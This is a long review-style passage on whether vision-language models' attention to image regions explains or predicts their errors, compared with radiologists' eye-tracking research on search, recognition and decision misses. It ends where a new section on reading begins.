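An image usually takes up many more tokens than a question, so the total attention on it is a poor guide to how much each patch receives. Liu and colleagues therefore compute relative attention per token, which is the average weight per token in one part of the input divided by the average across the whole input. Suppose an input has 500 image tokens and 100 text tokens, and each group gets half of the attention. The average over all 600 tokens is 1/600. Each image token gets an average of 0.5/500, or 0.6 times the overall average, while each text token gets an average of 0.5/100, or 3 times the overall average.

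In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with 32 layers, the early layers attend mostly to the question. Later layers give image tokens relatively more attention, though still less per token than text. The first layer spreads its attention almost evenly over the image, while layers 16 to 26 concentrate theirs on a few small areas.

To check whether these were the right areas, Liu and colleagues used VisualCOT, a dataset in which people have drawn boxes around the evidence for each question. They compared attention to tokens inside and outside the boxes, separately for questions the model answered correctly and incorrectly. In the deeper layers, tokens inside the boxes got much more attention in both groups. In one example, a model attends to the right part of a product photo but wrongly links "logitech" with "nano receiver", two terms that probably occur together often in its training text.

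These are averages, so a high value among wrong answers doesn't mean that attention reached the evidence in every one. If it reached the evidence in 60 percent of the errors and missed it in the other 40 percent, average attention to the evidence would still be well above the average for the rest of the image. Kundel's group avoided this problem by sorting misses one by one.

The comparison also needs a better baseline. Some parts of an image, such as large print, may attract attention whatever the question is. A model that attended to conspicuous text regardless of the question would appear to have found the evidence, much as Kliegl's simulated reader appeared to spend longer on difficult words. Asking two questions about the same image would show how much the model's attention depends on the question.

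### Choosing layers and highlighting what they attend to

Liu and colleagues next looked for the layers that locate evidence best. They took 100 questions from TextVQA, a dataset about text in photographs, and averaged the attention weights over the heads in each layer. They then computed each layer's AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen evidence patch gets more attention than a random patch from elsewhere in the image, and kept the top 10 percent of layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the four selected layers averaged 0.92, compared with 0.84 for all layers. In Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, the figures were 0.80 and 0.65. The selected layers are "deep" only in a loose sense, since in the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B they were layers 13 to 16.

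This AUROC measures localisation by comparing the attention weights of evidence patches with those of other patches. It does not use the model's answers, so a model could score 1.0 and get every question wrong. It also depends only on how the patches rank by weight. If each of 10 evidence patches gets a weight of 0.0002 and each of 490 other patches gets 0.0001, the AUROC is 1.0, yet the evidence receives only about 4 percent of the attention to the image.

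The selected layers supply a map for highlighting the image. The method, called Visual Evidence Augmentation, averages their attention to each patch, removes isolated spikes and blurs the result into a smooth map of scores, *e*. It then multiplies the brightness of each pixel by

0.5 + 0.5*e*

so a pixel with a score of 1 keeps its full brightness and a pixel with a score of 0 loses half of it. The model answers the question again from the altered image.

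Liu and colleagues tested this on eight models and four sets of questions about text in photographs, documents, receipts and infographics. The share of answers that exactly matched the correct one rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points, and by 3.6 to 11.1 points for individual models. Just telling the models to focus on the relevant evidence made almost no difference.

The gains are weaker evidence about the models' own attention than they seem. Extracting attention maps from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models took too much memory, so Liu and colleagues gave these four models images highlighted with the attention of a different one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The 11.1-point gain comes from this group. On average the four models with borrowed maps gained 5.8 points and the four with their own maps gained 5.5, so a map from another model apparently works about as well. (Circles on chest X-rays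 likewise helped radiologists whether or not their own gaze had determined where the circles went.)

The highlighting runs also used a different prompt, with an instruction to use only words from the picture, especially those in the highlighted region. That instruction alone could improve the score when the answer is printed in the image and only an exact match counts. And a method that has the model describe the image before answering, without using attention, gained about 3.6 points.

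Even if highlighting alone improved the model's answers, that would not show that the model had perceived the evidence the first time. Someone who misreads a small sign may read it correctly once the clutter around it is covered. Krupinski and colleagues explained the effect of their circles in a similar way.

### Overridden or never read

When a model attends to the right region but answers wrongly, there are two plausible explanations, and the attention map would look the same under either. The model may have encoded the content it needed, but something else, such as a memorised fact, determined the answer. Or the attention weights may be high at that location even though the model didn't encode the needed content. For example, a model asked for the total on a receipt might attend to the correct line and encode that it contains a price, but not the digits.

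To tell these apart, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that tries to recover a particular fact from the model's internal vectors. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, used one to investigate errors on altered pictures of familiar things, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. Five leading models of early 2025 answered every question about the original pictures correctly. On the altered ones, only 17 percent of their answers were right, and 76 percent matched the memorised fact. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2 percent, while people who saw the altered animals for two seconds got 94 percent right. Two of the models also gave confidence ratings, which averaged 91 percent although only 18 percent of their answers were right.

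Vo and colleagues show attention maps in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B attends to the right region and still gives the wrong answer. The maps are selected examples, so they don't show how common this is. They also come from the model's final layer, while Liu and colleagues found that layers 18, 22 and 24 of the model's 28 located evidence best.

The probes are more informative. Vo and colleagues trained them on a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals. They also trained probes to distinguish pictures of four rectangles from pictures of five.

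| Accuracy on held-out images | Animals | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder's output | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 100% |
| The model's own answers | 49.7% | 65.5% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

The model answered "four" for more than 99 percent of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the vision encoder detects the extra leg, but the language model overrides that information with memorised knowledge.

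That reading is reasonable but has problems. The five-legged animals are existing pictures with a leg added, so a probe could learn to detect traces of the editing. This doesn't apply to the rectangles, which are simple drawings. But the model did badly on those too, and there is no standard number of rectangles in a drawing for it to have memorised. So at least some of its trouble lies in turning encoded information into a count. The last-layer probe also averages over tokens, so it shows that the information is present somewhere in that layer, which may not be where the model computes its answer.

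Two other results from the same study suggest that overriding is only part of the explanation. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds that make the subjects recognisable, the share of memorised answers fell by 41 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 21. Other wrong answers replaced about half of the lost memorised ones. In another test, they showed o4-mini, an OpenAI model, labelled examples of a normal and a five-legged animal, and told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Memorised answers dropped from 97 to 13 percent, but accuracy only reached 8 percent. If the models had the correct count all along and the memorised answer was merely overriding it, accuracy should have risen much more.

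*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that both explanations are sometimes right. The models received two images, one with a marked point or shape and the other with four marked candidates, and had to pick the matching candidate. Zhang trained a probe on the vectors at the answer position, the token from which the model produces its answer, so the probe could use only information that had reached that position.

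When matching exact copies of abstract squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 41 percent of the time, while a probe at the answer position was correct 64 percent of the time. A preference for particular answer letters could not explain the gap. Information about the match had reached the answer position, but the output did not reflect it. On a harder task, matching corresponding parts of two different objects of the same kind, the model scored 44 percent and the same type of probe scored 43. A probe that read the marked regions of the images directly scored 16 points higher than the one at the answer position, so the information was in the image tokens but had not reached the answer position.

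The squiggle errors resemble the overriding that Vo and colleagues describe, but a squiggle has no memorised answer, and the gap was about as large for shapes with familiar names. Zhang also tested whether the model used the component the probe had found. Removing it from the vectors, or amplifying it up to four times, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so a probe can recover information that has no detectable effect on the answer. The test has limited power, though, because even pushing the same vectors directly towards a different letter changed only 3 to 4 percent of the squiggle answers.

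For the errors where the match never arrived, Zhang corrected some by retraining only the query and key matrices of a few heads that compare the two images. Accuracy rose by 25 to 28 points, mostly because tokens for the wrong candidates stopped attending to the marked point. Attention to the right place before retraining was therefore partly a symptom of the error.

Attention to the evidence region also can't be treated as attention to the evidence, because vision encoders mix information between patches. The vector for a patch of background can contain information about the object next to it. *Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) used causal tracing, which corrupts the input and then selectively restores internal vectors to identify those that most affect the answer. The image tokens with the most effect often lay outside the target region. An attention map could therefore show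 attention outside the box when the model is using information about the object, or inside the box when the useful information is elsewhere.

### Whether attention predicts a wrong answer

An attention map that can't explain an error may not help to detect one either, even though a sharply focused map is commonly thought to mean a trustworthy answer. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) measured how concentrated the attention was in three open models and compared this with correctness on 3,090 questions. The correlations for two measures of focus were close to zero, at 0.001 and −0.012. PaliGemma, for example, attended to one compact area when asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, and wrongly answered no.

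A model can attend sharply to the wrong place, so these results leave open whether attention to the correct region predicts a correct answer. They do count against using the sharpness of a heat map as a sign of reliability, which matters in practice because nobody knows the correct region in advance.

Mann and colleagues also tested other signals on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in the picture. Focus had an AUROC of 0.50 for separating right from wrong answers, and the models' output confidence had 0.53 to 0.55. A probe on the models' internal vectors reached 0.96 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.97 for Qwen2-VL and 0.74 for PaliGemma. Those vectors also encode the question, so a fair test of the probe would include a baseline that predicts correctness from the item alone. A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA reached 0.73, so attention contains some information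 about correctness, but a person couldn't see it on an attention map.

The patches that got the most attention did matter for the answers. Masking the top 30 percent lowered accuracy by 8 points in LLaVA and 11 in PaliGemma, though masking that much of a picture would probably do some harm whichever patches were chosen.

A different group, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, tried to predict the type of error as well. Their questions required both recognising something and knowing a fact about it, such as where the moth in a photo is native to. They used a series of tests to sort each model's results:

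- The model recognises the moth if it says yes to the correct name and no to three wrong ones.
- If it doesn't, the fault may lie in the image. The researchers created such cases by degrading images until recognition failed.
- If it recognises the moth but answers wrongly, they repeat the question with the moth's name in it. A correct answer now means that the model had the fact but could not retrieve it from the picture. Another wrong answer suggests that it lacks the fact.

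They then trained linear classifiers to predict these outcomes before the model had written anything. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, multiplied by 100 and averaged over four models. Higher is better, as with AUROC, but the score from random guessing differs between rows because it depends on how common each outcome is.

| What the classifier predicts | Vector at the last image token | Vectors at the last eight prompt tokens | Attention weights | Guessing |
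|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises the subject | 86.7 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 74.5 |
| Whether image damage caused the failure to recognise it | 97.0 | 65.9 | 66.6 | 31.4 |
| Whether it answers correctly after recognising it | 36.0 | 62.7 | 50.5 | 29.6 |
| Whether naming the subject fixes a wrong answer | 33.2 | 52.3 | 44.9 | 49.8 |

Attention weights were never the best predictor, and on the last question they did worse than guessing. The classifier may have reached 97.0 simply by detecting artificial blur, noise or compression, which only the damaged images had. More importantly, the attention features cover only weights from the last eight tokens of the prompt to a few tokens just before them. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues did not measure attention to the evidence region, so their results can't show whether that measurement would have helped to sort the errors.

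Basavaraj R M and Chandel (2026) come closer to testing this in *The Illusion of Grounding*. They gave four models a photo and a short document that contradicted it, for instance about the colour of a bus. They measured the visual share of attention, which is the weight on image tokens as a fraction of the weight on the image and the text after it. In these conflicts, a low visual share predicted that the answer would follow the document, with AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.77.

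This is a real association, and a much stronger one than the association for focus. But some photos show the bus less clearly, and an unclear photo could both draw less attention and lead the model to rely on the document. The researchers treat the result as correlational. The label "following the document" is also imperfect, because in 28 to 41 percent of matched pairs, a model named the same thing whether it appeared in the photo or in the document, and so may have preferred that answer.

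A misleading document can raise the visual share on all items while the items with the lowest share still go wrong most often. Comparing only the averages between conditions would therefore give the false impression that attending to the image makes models worse. In three of the four models, the visual share was slightly higher when the document was misleading than when it was correct, while accuracy fell from 93 or 94 percent to between 32 and 54 percent.

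Basavaraj R M and Chandel also have a way to separate errors of perception from errors of weighing evidence, and it doesn't rely on attention. They measure how strongly a model favours each answer when it has only the photo, only the document, or both. Strength is in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of the document's answer against the photo's, after subtracting any preference that the model has with neither source. If the two sources are independent, an ideal reasoner simply adds the two values. The researchers fitted

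combined log-odds = *w*ᵢ × (photo alone) + *w*ₜ × (document alone)

where both weights would be 1 for the ideal reasoner. For LLaVA-1.6 they were 0.63 for the photo and 0.78 for the document. Suppose the photo alone gives −2, which favours the photo's answer by about 7 to 1, and the document alone gives 1.8, which favours its own claim by about 6 to 1. The sum is −0.2, so the photo should win narrowly. With LLaVA-1.6's weights the result is +0.14, and the document wins. This is an error of weighing, because the model could answer correctly from the photo. If the photo alone had given a value near zero, the fault would have been in perception. InternVL3 had the opposite tendency, with 0.90 for the photo and 0.61 for the document.

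### Where the comparison with radiologists fails

Kundel's three kinds of miss have rough counterparts in these models.

| Kind of miss | Radiologist | Nearest counterpart in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The eyes never reach the lesion | Little attention goes to the evidence region |
| Recognition | A brief look, and no report | Attention goes there, but the needed content is not encoded |
| Decision | A long look, and no report | The content is encoded, but the answer contradicts it |

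"Seeing but not believing" claims that many model errors are decision errors. The attention maps are evidence only that these are not search errors, and even that is uncertain.

Kundel's group used dwell time to separate recognition errors from decision errors, but models have no equivalent of dwell time. Every token passes through every layer, however hard the question is. The model can't move on early, so attention to the evidence in layers 14 to 19 is not a longer look than attention in layer 14 alone. Researchers have to use probes instead, or tests like the one with the photo and the document. These are arguably better than the 480-millisecond threshold, since they examine what the model encoded or can answer.

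The concept of a search error doesn't transfer well to models either. Radiologists almost never report a small nodule without looking near it, but a vision encoder processes every patch before the language model attends to any of them, and it can spread information about an object to other patches. Given what Kumar S and colleagues found, low attention to the evidence region doesn't establish that the model missed the evidence.

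"Seeing" also means different things for people and models. An eye tracker shows that the image of the lesion fell on the fovea. When a model is said to have "seen the evidence", this often means only that its attention weights were large. Zhang's results show that two errors can both involve information in the image tokens but arise at different points on the way to the answer.

Finally, some model errors don't fit any of the three categories. One of the models that Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues tested recognised a pale tussock moth but placed it on the East Coast of North America, when it is native to Europe and Asia. Better attention to the moth would not have helped, because the picture didn't contain the answer. In 51 to 64 percent of all cases in their set of questions about plants and animals, the model recognised the species and still answered wrongly after the researchers had named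 it.

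## Expert gaze, and models whose attention resembles it

Experienced radiologists move their eyes differently from students and miss less. Someone who looks where experts look may not share any of their skill, though it is easy to assume they do. People make the same assumption about an AI model when a map of its attention resembles a record of human gaze.

The reasoning would be sound if experts were good because of where they look. But their gaze may instead result from what they know, in which case a student or a model could copy the gaze without gaining the knowledge.

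### How experts' gaze differs from novices'

Three reviews have pooled comparisons between experts and novices. Gegenfurtner, Lehtinen and Säljö (2011), in *Expertise Differences in the Comprehension of Visualizations*, combined 73 datasets from sport, medicine, transport and other fields, with 819 experts and 893 novices. The individual studies were small, averaging 11 experts and 13 novices, and only about 8 of each in medicine. Van der Gijp, Ravesloot and colleagues (2016), in *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance*, reviewed radiology alone and found 22 articles with 526 observers. Brams, Ziv and colleagues (2019), in *The Relationship Between Gaze Behavior, Expertise, and Performance*, covered 73 studies, 19 of them medical.

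| Measure | Radiology, significant results only (van der Gijp and colleagues) | All fields, correlation with being an expert (Gegenfurtner and colleagues) | Medicine, difference in standard deviations (Brams and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the first fixation on the relevant area | Shorter for experts in 6 studies | −0.31 | 0.79 |
| Total number of fixations | Fewer for experts in 4 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
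| Fixations on the relevant area | More in 1, fewer in 1 | 0.53 | 1.45 |
| Share of the image covered | Less in 2, more in 2 | not reported | not reported |

The most consistent difference is that experts' eyes reach the lesion sooner, as Krupinski found with experienced mammographers. In the studies van der Gijp and colleagues reviewed, experts typically fixated an abnormality within half a second to two seconds in mammograms and CT scans, and within about three seconds in X-rays of the chest and bones. Novices usually took one and a half to two times as long.

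The difference is still too small to identify an expert reliably. If the times follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.79 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen expert reaches the lesion before a randomly chosen novice about 71 percent of the time. The 0.79 estimate comes from five studies and has a 95 percent interval of 0.06 to 1.52, which corresponds to the expert being first about 52 to 86 percent of the time.

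It is much less clear that experts make fewer fixations. The four studies in the table all found this, but van der Gijp and colleagues counted only significant results, which leaves out every study that found no difference. Both pooled averages are close to zero, partly because the effect depends on the type of image. Gegenfurtner and colleagues found that experts made fewer fixations than novices on still pictures (a correlation of −0.22) and very slightly more on moving ones (0.05). In some tasks the gap is large. *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research* (2025) reports that novices made about 2,800 fixations on ten electrocardiograms and experts about 1,400.

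How much of an image experts look at also depends on the type of image, so there is no single expert pattern for a model to resemble. In two studies of chest X-rays, experts looked at less of the picture, but in two studies of chest CT scans, better performance was associated with looking at more of the scan. Drew and colleagues described two ways of scrolling through a CT scan: "scanners" search most of a slice before moving to the next, while "drillers" keep their eyes on one part of the lung and scroll quickly through the stack. The drillers covered more of the lung and found more nodules, but they also tended to have more experience, so drilling may not be why they found more.

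Experts and novices also differ in what attracts their eyes. *Nature of expertise in searching mammograms for breast masses* (Nodine, Kundel and colleagues, 1996) reported that bright blobs distracted people with no radiology training. On chest X-rays, untrained people spend a lot of time looking at the heart, which is conspicuous but rarely matters much for the report, while experts spend more time on the lungs.

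These findings show that experts direct their gaze differently and perform better, but not that one causes the other. Only 12 of the 73 studies that Brams and colleagues reviewed related gaze directly to performance. The rest compared groups, and groups separated by ten years of practice differ in many ways other than their eye movements.

### The holistic account

In 2007, Harold Kundel and colleagues found that radiologists fixated two-thirds of the cancers in a set of mammograms within the first second, according to *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* (2022). People make about four fixations a second, so the radiologists had no time to search the image first, and something else must have directed their eyes to the cancers.

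The usual explanation is that experts process the image holistically, taking in most of it at once. *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2017) describes several versions. In the best-known one, the expert compares a first impression of the whole image with remembered patterns of normal and abnormal anatomy. Any departure from normal draws the eyes, and the expert then examines that spot with the fovea to decide what it is. Novices lack these patterns, so they have to find lesions by looking from place to place.

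To test this, Kundel, Nodine and colleagues analyzed the time to first fixation on a cancer in 400 eye-tracking records from three institutions (*Using Gaze-tracking Data and Mixture Distribution Analysis to Support a Holistic Model*). They concluded that initial detection comes before scanning. They suggest that people may shift from "scan-look-detect" to "look-detect-scan" as they gain expertise.

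Better evidence comes from experiments in which the image disappears before the eyes can search it. In 1975, Kundel and Nodine showed experienced radiologists chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds, and the radiologists noticed about 70 percent of the abnormalities. The glimpse experiments with mammograms by Evans and colleagues (2013), and others like them, later gave similar results. Performance in these studies corresponds to a *d*′ of about 1. (This measure is the distance between a person's average response to abnormal images and to normal ones, in standard deviations, and 0 is chance. With bell-shaped responses, a *d*′ of 1 gives an AUROC of about 0.76.)

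The ability depends on training. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (2021), untrained people did no better than chance at telling abnormal mammograms from normal ones, even with unlimited time. Experts also do worse when they can't see the whole image at once. Sheridan and Reingold cite a study in which radiologists were less accurate when a chest image appeared in six sections, one after another.

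It is less certain that the first impression guides the search, because the radiologists in Evans's experiments could only guess where the abnormality was. An impression without a location can't direct the eyes, so it can't explain the fast first fixations. *Finding cancer in mammograms* (2018) disputes this result. Its radiologists located abnormalities at better than chance after 250 milliseconds, and it attributes most apparent failures to tests that underestimated what people knew, for instance by demanding too precise a response. If it is right, the glimpse studies are consistent with the fast fixations, but the question is still open.

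Radiologists' first impressions are also unreliable. When 39 radiologists judged the same mammograms twice, seeing them for half a second each time, only 13 reached a reliability of 0.6, the minimum standard in *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (2023). Agreement between different radiologists was 0.31. A signal this noisy can be a poor guide to a particular image even if it is real on average.

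Sheridan and Reingold describe the most direct test, which Litchfield and Donovan carried out in 2016. Experts and novices saw either a medical image for 250 milliseconds or a meaningless mask. They then searched the image through a small window, 2.5 degrees in radius, that moved with their eyes. If experts use the first glance to plan their search, the preview should have helped them, but it did not improve accuracy for either group, and in some cases people did worse after it. Experts searched slightly more efficiently after a preview, but only when every image was a chest X-ray, and the trend was not significant.

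Sheridan and Reingold reply that holistic processing may continue throughout the search, so the small window would have interfered with it. This is possible, and some versions of the account already included this idea, but it gives up the prediction that was easiest to test, that a first glance is valuable by itself. Their proposal for a new test is better. Researchers would vary the size of the window to find out how much of the image each group needs to see at once. If the account is right, experts should use a larger window than novices, and only with images from their own field. Chess research has already found this pattern. Skilled players take in a wider area than weaker ones when looking at positions from real games, but not when the pieces are placed at random.

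A fast first fixation also has simpler explanations. Experts know where lesions usually occur, just as people know not to look for a pepper grinder on the kitchen floor, to use Wu and Wolfe's example. Wu and Wolfe add that covert attention moves faster than the eyes, so it may have found the lesion before the first saccade. Nodules also have simple features, such as a round shape, that guide attention in any search.

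There is good evidence that training lets radiologists pick something up from a glance, but much weaker evidence that the glance makes their diagnoses accurate. *Contributions of global and local processing on medical image perception* (2023) suggests that experienced readers' advantage after half a second came mostly from a global impression, and that their improvement when they saw the same mammogram again for two and a half seconds came mostly from local detail.

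### Skill that the gaze record misses

In the glimpse experiments, experts and novices differ in skill, but an eye tracker would record one fixation in the same place for both. In *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* (2019), radiologists reported 64 percent of the nodules shown in brief presentations, compared with 49 percent for people without training. A higher hit rate can also reflect a greater willingness to say yes, but the mammogram studies avoid this problem by using *d*′.

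When people are free to look around, some of their skill affects their eye movements, but the gaze record doesn't show why the eyes moved. Suppose three people each fixate a nodule one second after a chest X-ray appears. A radiologist noticed at first glance that something was wrong there. A student has learned to start with the upper lung, where the nodule is. Someone with no training was attracted by a bright spot. Their gaze records could be identical up to that point, though only the radiologist may be able to say what the spot is.

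A similar pattern appears outside medicine. Brams and colleagues include a study in which 30 ice-hockey referees, half with about 12 years of experience and half with about 3, judged from video clips whether to call a penalty. The more experienced referees were more accurate, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the number or duration of their fixations. The study did not report where the referees looked, so the groups may have differed in that.

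Experts may also take in information from places they do not fixate. Chess experts look more at the middle of the board than at individual pieces, which suggests that they identify the pieces with peripheral vision. When pathologists were asked which parts of a tissue image they would magnify, experts were more likely than others to choose parts they had never fixated. A model that attended only to the places experts fixate would therefore miss some of the information experts use.

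The best way to test whether expert gaze produces expert performance is to teach novices to look as experts do. Van der Gijp and colleagues found only one experiment that did this, in which Ellen Kok and colleagues trained 75 novices to view chest X-rays. One group learned to search systematically, as experts had done with normal chest X-rays in the team's earlier experiment. Another learned to cover the whole image, and a third learned a non-systematic way of viewing. After training, the first group searched more systematically and the second covered more of the image, but neither diagnosed better than the third, and the full-coverage group did worse.

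This single experiment shows that a person can acquire a feature of expert gaze without acquiring any of the expertise. However, it taught general habits, not where an expert would look in each image. Showing novices an expert's fixations might work better, since it would point them to the lesion.

### Models whose attention resembles human gaze

Some vision transformers develop attention that resembles human gaze without being trained to. The best-known examples use DINO, which trains a model on unlabeled images by having it match its own outputs for different crops of the same picture. Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) compared the attention of DINO models with the gaze of people watching videos. Some attention heads in later layers attended to the parts of a figure that people look at, such as the face. Other heads attended to whole figures or the background.

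The resemblance is interesting because it arose without any gaze data, though only some of the model's attention heads show it. When a model has many heads, a few may match human gaze by chance, so researchers should choose the matching heads using one set of pictures and measure the resemblance on another.

Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, tested whether DINO's attention also picks out useful parts of a picture. They divided each photograph into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and took the attention map from the model's last layer, keeping the highest weight that any head gave each patch. They revealed a 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 square of patches around the highest point, removed that area from the map, and moved to the next highest point, up to ten times. After each step, the model tried to classify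 the photograph from the patches revealed so far.

The model kept most of the accuracy it had on full images, and in some cases did better. DINO's maps also picked more informative regions than models built to predict human gaze. If regions were useful because they resembled human gaze, the gaze-prediction models should have picked the more informative ones. However, the comparison favored DINO because the same model chose the regions and classified them, and those regions might not help a different classifier as much.

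In 2020, Ekta Sood and colleagues recorded people's eye movements as they read film plots and answered questions, and compared these with the attention of neural networks doing the same task. More human-like attention was associated with better answers in two older kinds of network, but not in XLNet, a transformer that answered best of all. These models are long out of date, but the result is still a counterexample to the idea that better models must attend more like people.

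It also matters which people a model resembles. Most of these comparisons use gaze data from ordinary viewers looking at everyday scenes. On a mammogram, ordinary viewers look at bright blobs. A model whose attention matched theirs would be attending like a novice, so a high similarity score could count against it.

### Correcting for the centre of the image

Photographers usually put their subject in the middle, and people tend to look there. A model trained on photographs can learn that the middle patches are the most informative. Its attention will then match human gaze on most pictures, even if neither depends on what is in the picture.

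Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *EVA*, use a score that corrects for this. It starts from standard measures of similarity and places each on a scale between two reference points: the score of human gaze, and the score of a model that always looks at a corner. It then subtracts the value for a model that always looks at the centre. For one measure, the result is

corrected similarity = (model − centre) / (human − corner)

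Suppose human gaze scores 0.80, the corner 0.50, the centre 0.66 and the model 0.69. Without the subtraction, the model seems to have come 63 percent of the way from the corner to human gaze. The corrected value is 0.03 / 0.30, or 0.10, because most of the apparent similarity came from looking at the centre. A model that scored 0.64 would get a negative value, meaning it matched human gaze less well than one that always looked at the centre.

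The correction makes a large difference. Pan and colleagues compared models that were trained only on category labels and see a picture through a series of small crops, which are closer to fixations than attention weights are. The AUROC below measures how well the models' choices of location separate the places people fixated from other places. The corrected score averages several such measures and adds a term for how similarly the model and people move from place to place.

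| Model | Classification accuracy | AUROC for human fixations | Corrected similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | 79.8% | 0.692 | 0.064 |
| EVA without its main image-processing network | 62.4% | 0.703 | 0.057 |
| Saccader | 77.8% | 0.665 | −0.001 |
| MRAM, two scales | 58.2% | 0.674 | 0.057 |
| RAM, one scale | 62.3% | 0.654 | −0.041 |

After the correction, two of the five models match human gaze no better than a baseline that always picks the centre of the image. Before it, the attention of all five seemed to resemble human gaze somewhat, with every AUROC in the table between 0.65 and 0.71.

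The table also shows that similarity and accuracy are only loosely connected. Removing EVA's main image-processing network lowered its accuracy by 17 points but barely changed its similarity to human gaze. Saccader was nearly as accurate as EVA but had no corrected similarity. Pan and colleagues describe a trade-off in which changes that raise accuracy tend to make a model's gaze less human. EVA has both the highest accuracy and the highest corrected similarity in the table, so the trade-off is not inevitable, but a similarity score alone would be a poor guide to which of these models classifies best.

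Researchers can also check for shared biases by comparing a model's attention on one picture with people's gaze on a different one. Any similarity that remains after this swap can't come from anything specific to one picture. The check is especially useful for medical images such as chest X-rays, where the lungs are always in roughly the same place. A model that always attends to the lungs will match radiologists' gaze quite well, and almost as well after a swap. Only the similarity that disappears could come from finding a particular nodule.

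### Training attention towards gaze

Researchers have also tried to create the resemblance on purpose. In *Gaze-VLM*, Pani and Yang (2025) trained vision-language models on videos from head-mounted cameras, made while an eye tracker recorded where the wearer was looking. The models had to describe what the wearer was doing, or what would happen in the next two seconds. During training, Pani and Yang minimised

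text error + λ × *D*(attention, gaze)

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and λ sets how much the match matters. Suppose an image has two patches and 90 percent of the gaze falls on the first. If the model divides its attention equally, *D* is 0.51. If it gives the first patch 80 percent, *D* falls to 0.04. Training therefore pushes attention towards the places where the wearer looked. Once trained, the models need no gaze data.

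Models trained with gaze scored up to 11 percent higher at predicting what came next, and around 7 percent higher at describing the current activity, than the same models trained without it. The scores measure how close in meaning a model's description is to a reference description written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, not how often the model answers correctly.

The gains are plausible because people often look at an object just before they reach for it. Gaze in these videos therefore contains information about the next action, and the training passes some of it on to the model. This doesn't show that attention helps because it is human-like. Part of the gain might also come from concentrating attention on a small area near the middle of the head-mounted camera's frame. Training the same model towards a fixed central spot, or towards gaze from a different video, would separate these explanations.

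A further complication is that most studies of language models don't use recorded gaze. Of the 23 systems that Lopez-Cardona and colleagues list, only eight do. Nearly all the others use gaze that another model predicted from the text or image, since real recordings are expensive and rarely available when a system is in use. Predicted gaze can still help, for instance by showing which words tend to slow readers down. But it contains no information about how a particular reader understood the text, so it is a kind of item-only baseline.

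### Testing on unfamiliar cases

If a model's attention resembles human gaze more than the centre of the image or a swapped picture would predict, this is evidence that the model responds to some of the same things people do. Its attention is then a reasonable first guess about which regions to crop or enlarge. The resemblance doesn't show whether the model can identify what it is attending to, and familiar cases are a poor test of that. For example, if nodules in the training images are usually in the upper lung, a model can learn to attend there and answer "nodule". On similar images, its attention will then resemble an expert's gaze and its answer will often be right.

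Human expertise is narrow. According to Sheridan and Reingold, radiologists are no better than novices at finding the cartoon character Waldo in a crowd, and skill with chest X-rays does not transfer directly to mammograms. So even a radiologist's record on familiar images is limited evidence of how well they will read unfamiliar ones, and we have less reason to be confident in a model that shares only the radiologist's gaze.

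One useful test would pair images that attract the same gaze but need different answers. One image could contain a nodule and the other, in the same place, a harmless blood vessel seen end-on. An expert would look at that spot in both images. A model that attends to the spot and always answers "nodule" would match the expert's gaze but get only half the answers right. The test could also include nodules in parts of the lung where the training images had none, so that knowing the usual locations would not help.

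The test has to measure accuracy as well as resemblance. Pan and colleagues trained EVA to classify everyday photographs, then compared its sequence of glimpses with the gaze of people searching similar photographs for an object. The comparison can show whether the resemblance carries over to a new task, but not whether EVA could find the object. A test that measured both resemblance and accuracy could check whether the model is right more often on the images where its attention is closest to an expert's. It would also need to account for how difficult each image is, because a large, obvious lesion attracts everyone's gaze and is easy to diagnose.

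## Whether eye movements show that a reader understood

Researchers can check a radiologist's report against a lesion whose location they know, but understanding has no location in a text. Studies of reading therefore usually ask people questions about what they have read and try to predict the answers from their eye movements. Eye movements are a good guide to which words are hard and a fair guide to who reads well, but so far they have been a poor guide to whether someone understood a particular paragraph.

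### Words that slow the eyes down

Readers look longer at words that are rare, long or unexpected. Mézière, Yu and colleagues (2025) call the effect of rarity one of the most robust findings in eye-movement research in *Using Eye Movements From a “Read-Only” Task to Predict Text Comprehension*. This effect usually appears in the first fixation on a word, so readers must register something about the word's familiarity within about a quarter of a second.

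Researchers now often use a language model to measure how unexpected a word is. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and a word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits.

Language has much less influence on which words readers skip than on how long they look at the words they fixate. A model of eye control that uses no linguistic information can account for most of the variation in skipping, but not for fixation times.

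These effects are averages over many words and readers, and they have more to do with recognizing words than understanding them. A student may slow down at "parsimonious" because the word is rare, and still not know what it means.

### Why a long look can precede a wrong answer

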